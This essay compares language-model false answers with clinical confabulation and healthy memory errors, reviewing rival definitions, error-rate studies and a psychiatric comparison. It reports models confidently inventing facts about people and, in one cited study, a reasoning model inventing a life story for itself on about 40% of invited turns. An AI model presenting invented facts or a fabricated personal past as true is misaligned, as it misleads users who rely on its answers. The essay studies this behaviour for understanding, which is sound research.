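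A third camp prefers "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for their truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Michaelian's account similarly allows confabulations to be true, since an unreliable process can produce a true answer. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) adds that the program is working as designed, so its errors are not pathological.

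This description fits Bielik-11B, which answered every question about invented people, better than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to name a sport for someone it did not recognise. Developers now train many models to decline when they lack the answer. In such a model, a false answer about a half-known person is a failure of that training, whether or not we call it confabulation.

### One word for nearly opposite errors

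Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. They exclude errors a model makes consistently because it was trained on false text.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again many times, varying the wording, the instructions and the randomness of the output without adding hints. If any attempt gives the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, a name that comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If every attempt is wrong and none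 expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. If every attempt fails but at least one expresses uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

The two definitions sort confident errors like this:

| Answers when the question is repeated | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
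| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer each time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The sotorasib error is not a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition, because the model sometimes gets the answer right. A model that always gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace would meet their definition but not Farquhar's. The two definitions overlap only in cases such as the three different wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

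Other papers define confabulation differently, so a confabulation rate means little without the definition used. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, defines it as inventing facts about unknown entities, which excludes errors about Tobias Renn, the imaginary potter, if the model recognises his name. *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, by Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, includes any unsupported or misleading information presented as fact. They found confabulation in 359 of 608 answers from Llama 3.1 8B (59%), but they had written the prompts to elicit it.

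Neither of the two main definitions fits clinical confabulation well. Patients' false answers are usually not arbitrary. Patient C, for instance, drew on a job he had held 30 years earlier. Persistence is a better match, since Schnider describes patients who confused the past with the present for weeks or months. But Kim and colleagues attribute persistent model errors to missing or inaccessible knowledge, whereas many patients retrieve a real memory and apply it to the wrong time.

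Kim and colleagues' results are more useful than their label. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions, and sorted the errors under two sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| One instruction also allows "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

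Most of the persistent errors disappeared once the models were allowed to decline. The table overstates how often they would decline in practice, because a single "I don't know" among many wrong answers moves a question to the last column. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the few confabulations that remained.

The therapists in Granada gave patients similar advice, but the patients improved by giving more correct answers, not by declining more often. Permission to decline seems to help these models more than it helped the patients, although the two results are not directly comparable because the patients' treatment included much more than this advice.

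The semantic illusions also matter for moderately known entities. For a typical question of this kind, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A model may therefore have learned where Renn was born and still get it wrong under most wordings, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

### Kopelman's types as measurements

*The Character of Confabulation*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, applies Kopelman's two types directly to a model. It describes spontaneous confabulation as confident, elaborate and coherent, and provoked confabulation as a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. The researchers replaced three clinical features with numbers:

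- For confidence of delivery, they used the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest.
- For storytelling, they used a ratio that measures how much the answer elaborates.
- For failed self-monitoring, they used the gap between the model's reported confidence and its actual confidence.

They applied these to 200 answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave to trivia questions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, the model attempted every question, got 17% right and confabulated on 66%. They classed the confabulation as spontaneous on 29% of the questions and provoked on 37%. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right.

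Reasoning removed 69 refusals per 100 questions but added only 14 correct answers. The other 55 questions went from a refusal to some other kind of unsuccessful answer, a change that an accuracy score would miss. If each condition had 100 answers, the margin of error on the main percentages is about nine points, far too small to explain a change of this size. The same weights can therefore produce a model that mostly refuses or one that mostly invents, depending on the reasoning setting.

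The study shows much less about Kopelman's types. With so few answers, the difference between 29% and 37% could easily be chance. More importantly, *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes spontaneous confabulation as independent of any external stimulus. Every answer in this study was a response to a question, so all of the confabulations were provoked by the clinical definition. The study calls long, confident answers spontaneous, but a model that has just reasoned at length may write one for reasons unrelated to memory.

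The researchers also compared their automatic categories with their own hand labels for 50 answers. Agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for six categories, but it shows only that the automatic categories reproduce the researchers' labels. Nobody applied the same measurements to patients. A model this small also answers few questions correctly, and the abstract gives no breakdown by popularity, so the study cannot show whether confabulation peaks for moderately known entities.

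### A comparison from psychiatry

de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, make a broader comparison. They reserve "hallucination" for speech-recognition systems, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. They call language models' false answers confabulations, except when the model has simply learned a falsehood from its training text.

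Some researchers argue that patients and language models behave similarly, in that both fill gaps and produce something coherent, but that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different. In human memory, a monitoring process checks whether a retrieved memory fits the question and what the person has already said, and confabulation results when this process fails. Models have no episodic memory or executive control, and produce text from statistical patterns.

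The caution about mechanisms is sensible, but gap-filling is an awkward description of the behaviour that patients and models share. Dalla Barba and La Corte consider the gap-filling account of confabulation disproved, because most patients admit ignorance when asked something they certainly don't know. Gap-filling describes Henry's answer about his marriage, but it fits a model that never declines to answer much better than it fits most patients.

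De Boer and colleagues also conclude too quickly that models lack any monitoring of their own, though they grant that recent models show a rudimentary form. The features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions about unfamiliar names are a crude check. They can fail in a recognisable way, even though they do not verify the answer.

Some of the best human examples used in this comparison come from healthy people rather than patients. In one, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah who took them. This error has been treated as confabulation, but Kim and colleagues use it to define the alternative to confabulation. In another, eyewitnesses may falsely remember broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. These examples suggest comparing models with healthy people as well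 as with patients.

### Patients, healthy people and models

| | Patient who confabulates | Healthy person | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of memory | Mostly their own past and present situation, sometimes stories or public events | Facts and personal events | Facts learned from text, with no personal past |
| Unknown names | Usually admits ignorance | Usually admits ignorance, but may claim to know a name with familiar parts | Varies from frequent refusal to none |
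| Confidence in false answers | Very high | High when a wrong answer comes easily to mind | Often high |
| Repeating the question | Some false beliefs last for months, but the stability of single answers is unclear | Unclear | Some wrong answers change and others recur |
| Correction | Resists it, but can improve with systematic feedback | Usually accepts it | Can use it within the conversation, but its weights do not change |
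| Acting on the false belief | Common in severe cases | Will bet on a wrong answer | Possible for agents with tools, but tests of entity knowledge cover only answers |

The first row has one partial exception. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports that a reasoning model invented a life story for itself on about 40% of the turns in which a user described a personal experience and invited a similar one. The rate was still 22% when the model's instructions described it as a plain assistant. These stories sound more like clinical confabulation than a wrong birthplace does. But the model has no past to misremember, so it had no true answer to give, and an instruction was enough to stop the behaviour.

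Patients and models also respond differently to correction. Henry's story about adopting his children is what *Stranger than Fiction* calls a secondary confabulation, a false claim that defends an earlier one. A correction typed into a conversation becomes part of the text the model continues, so it can change the next answer, but the model may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. A patient with severe amnesia may also forget a correction, but the Granada patients improved on material they had not practised, so the feedback changed more than their memory of particular answers.

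Clinical confabulation and model errors differ most clearly in the actions they lead to. All 20 patients in the Granada trial acted on their false memories. Those who could walk tried to leave for work, and some who were partly paralysed tried to get up and do housework, so staff had to restrain them to prevent falls. An AI agent could also act on an invented fact, for example by sending an email to an address it made up. That would show that a false answer can have consequences, but not that the model has lost track of its situation or task.

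### Does a healthy mind fit better?

Model errors about moderately known entities seem closer to healthy people's mistakes than to confabulation after brain injury. For example, the Israelis who named the wrong state for Yale had intact memories and were answering the same sort of question that researchers put to models, about a fact they could have learned from reading. Familiarity with a name likewise seems to have substituted for knowledge of the fact when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write.

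Overclaiming, in which people claim to know things that do not exist, is more like a model describing a nonexistent person than one inventing a birthplace for a real but little-known person. Overclaiming also depends partly on how expert people believe they are, and nothing comparable explains why a model answers questions about one name but declines to answer about another.

The best argument for the clinical comparison is that provoked confabulation is not entirely separate from normal memory. Kopelman regarded it as normal remembering from a weak memory, and the models' memory of Renn's birthplace is weak in the same loose sense. Many healthy people who feel they know an answer still leave it blank, whereas Henry and the models give a complete one. Brain injury can also disturb the sense of familiarity. Every patient in the Granada trial found unknown faces familiar, a symptom called Fregoli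 syndrome, and such symptoms decreased or disappeared after treatment.

One experiment on models does look like an injury. Brzezinka pushed Gemma-4-12B towards familiarity, which disabled its normal check on unfamiliar names. But the push made the model treat every name as familiar, while the mid-frequency hypothesis concerns an unaltered model that answers questions about some names and declines to answer about others.

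The reply also depends on brain injury making people worse at questions about the world, and the evidence for that is mixed. Confabulating patients made more mistakes about fairy tales and historical events. In Kopelman's interviews, however, C and AB differed from the healthy people far more clearly on questions about their own lives than on general knowledge. His comparison was small, but in it the injury most clearly affected personal memory, which a model does not have. On questions about people like Renn, a model is more like the student who bets on a familiar name than like a confabulating patient.
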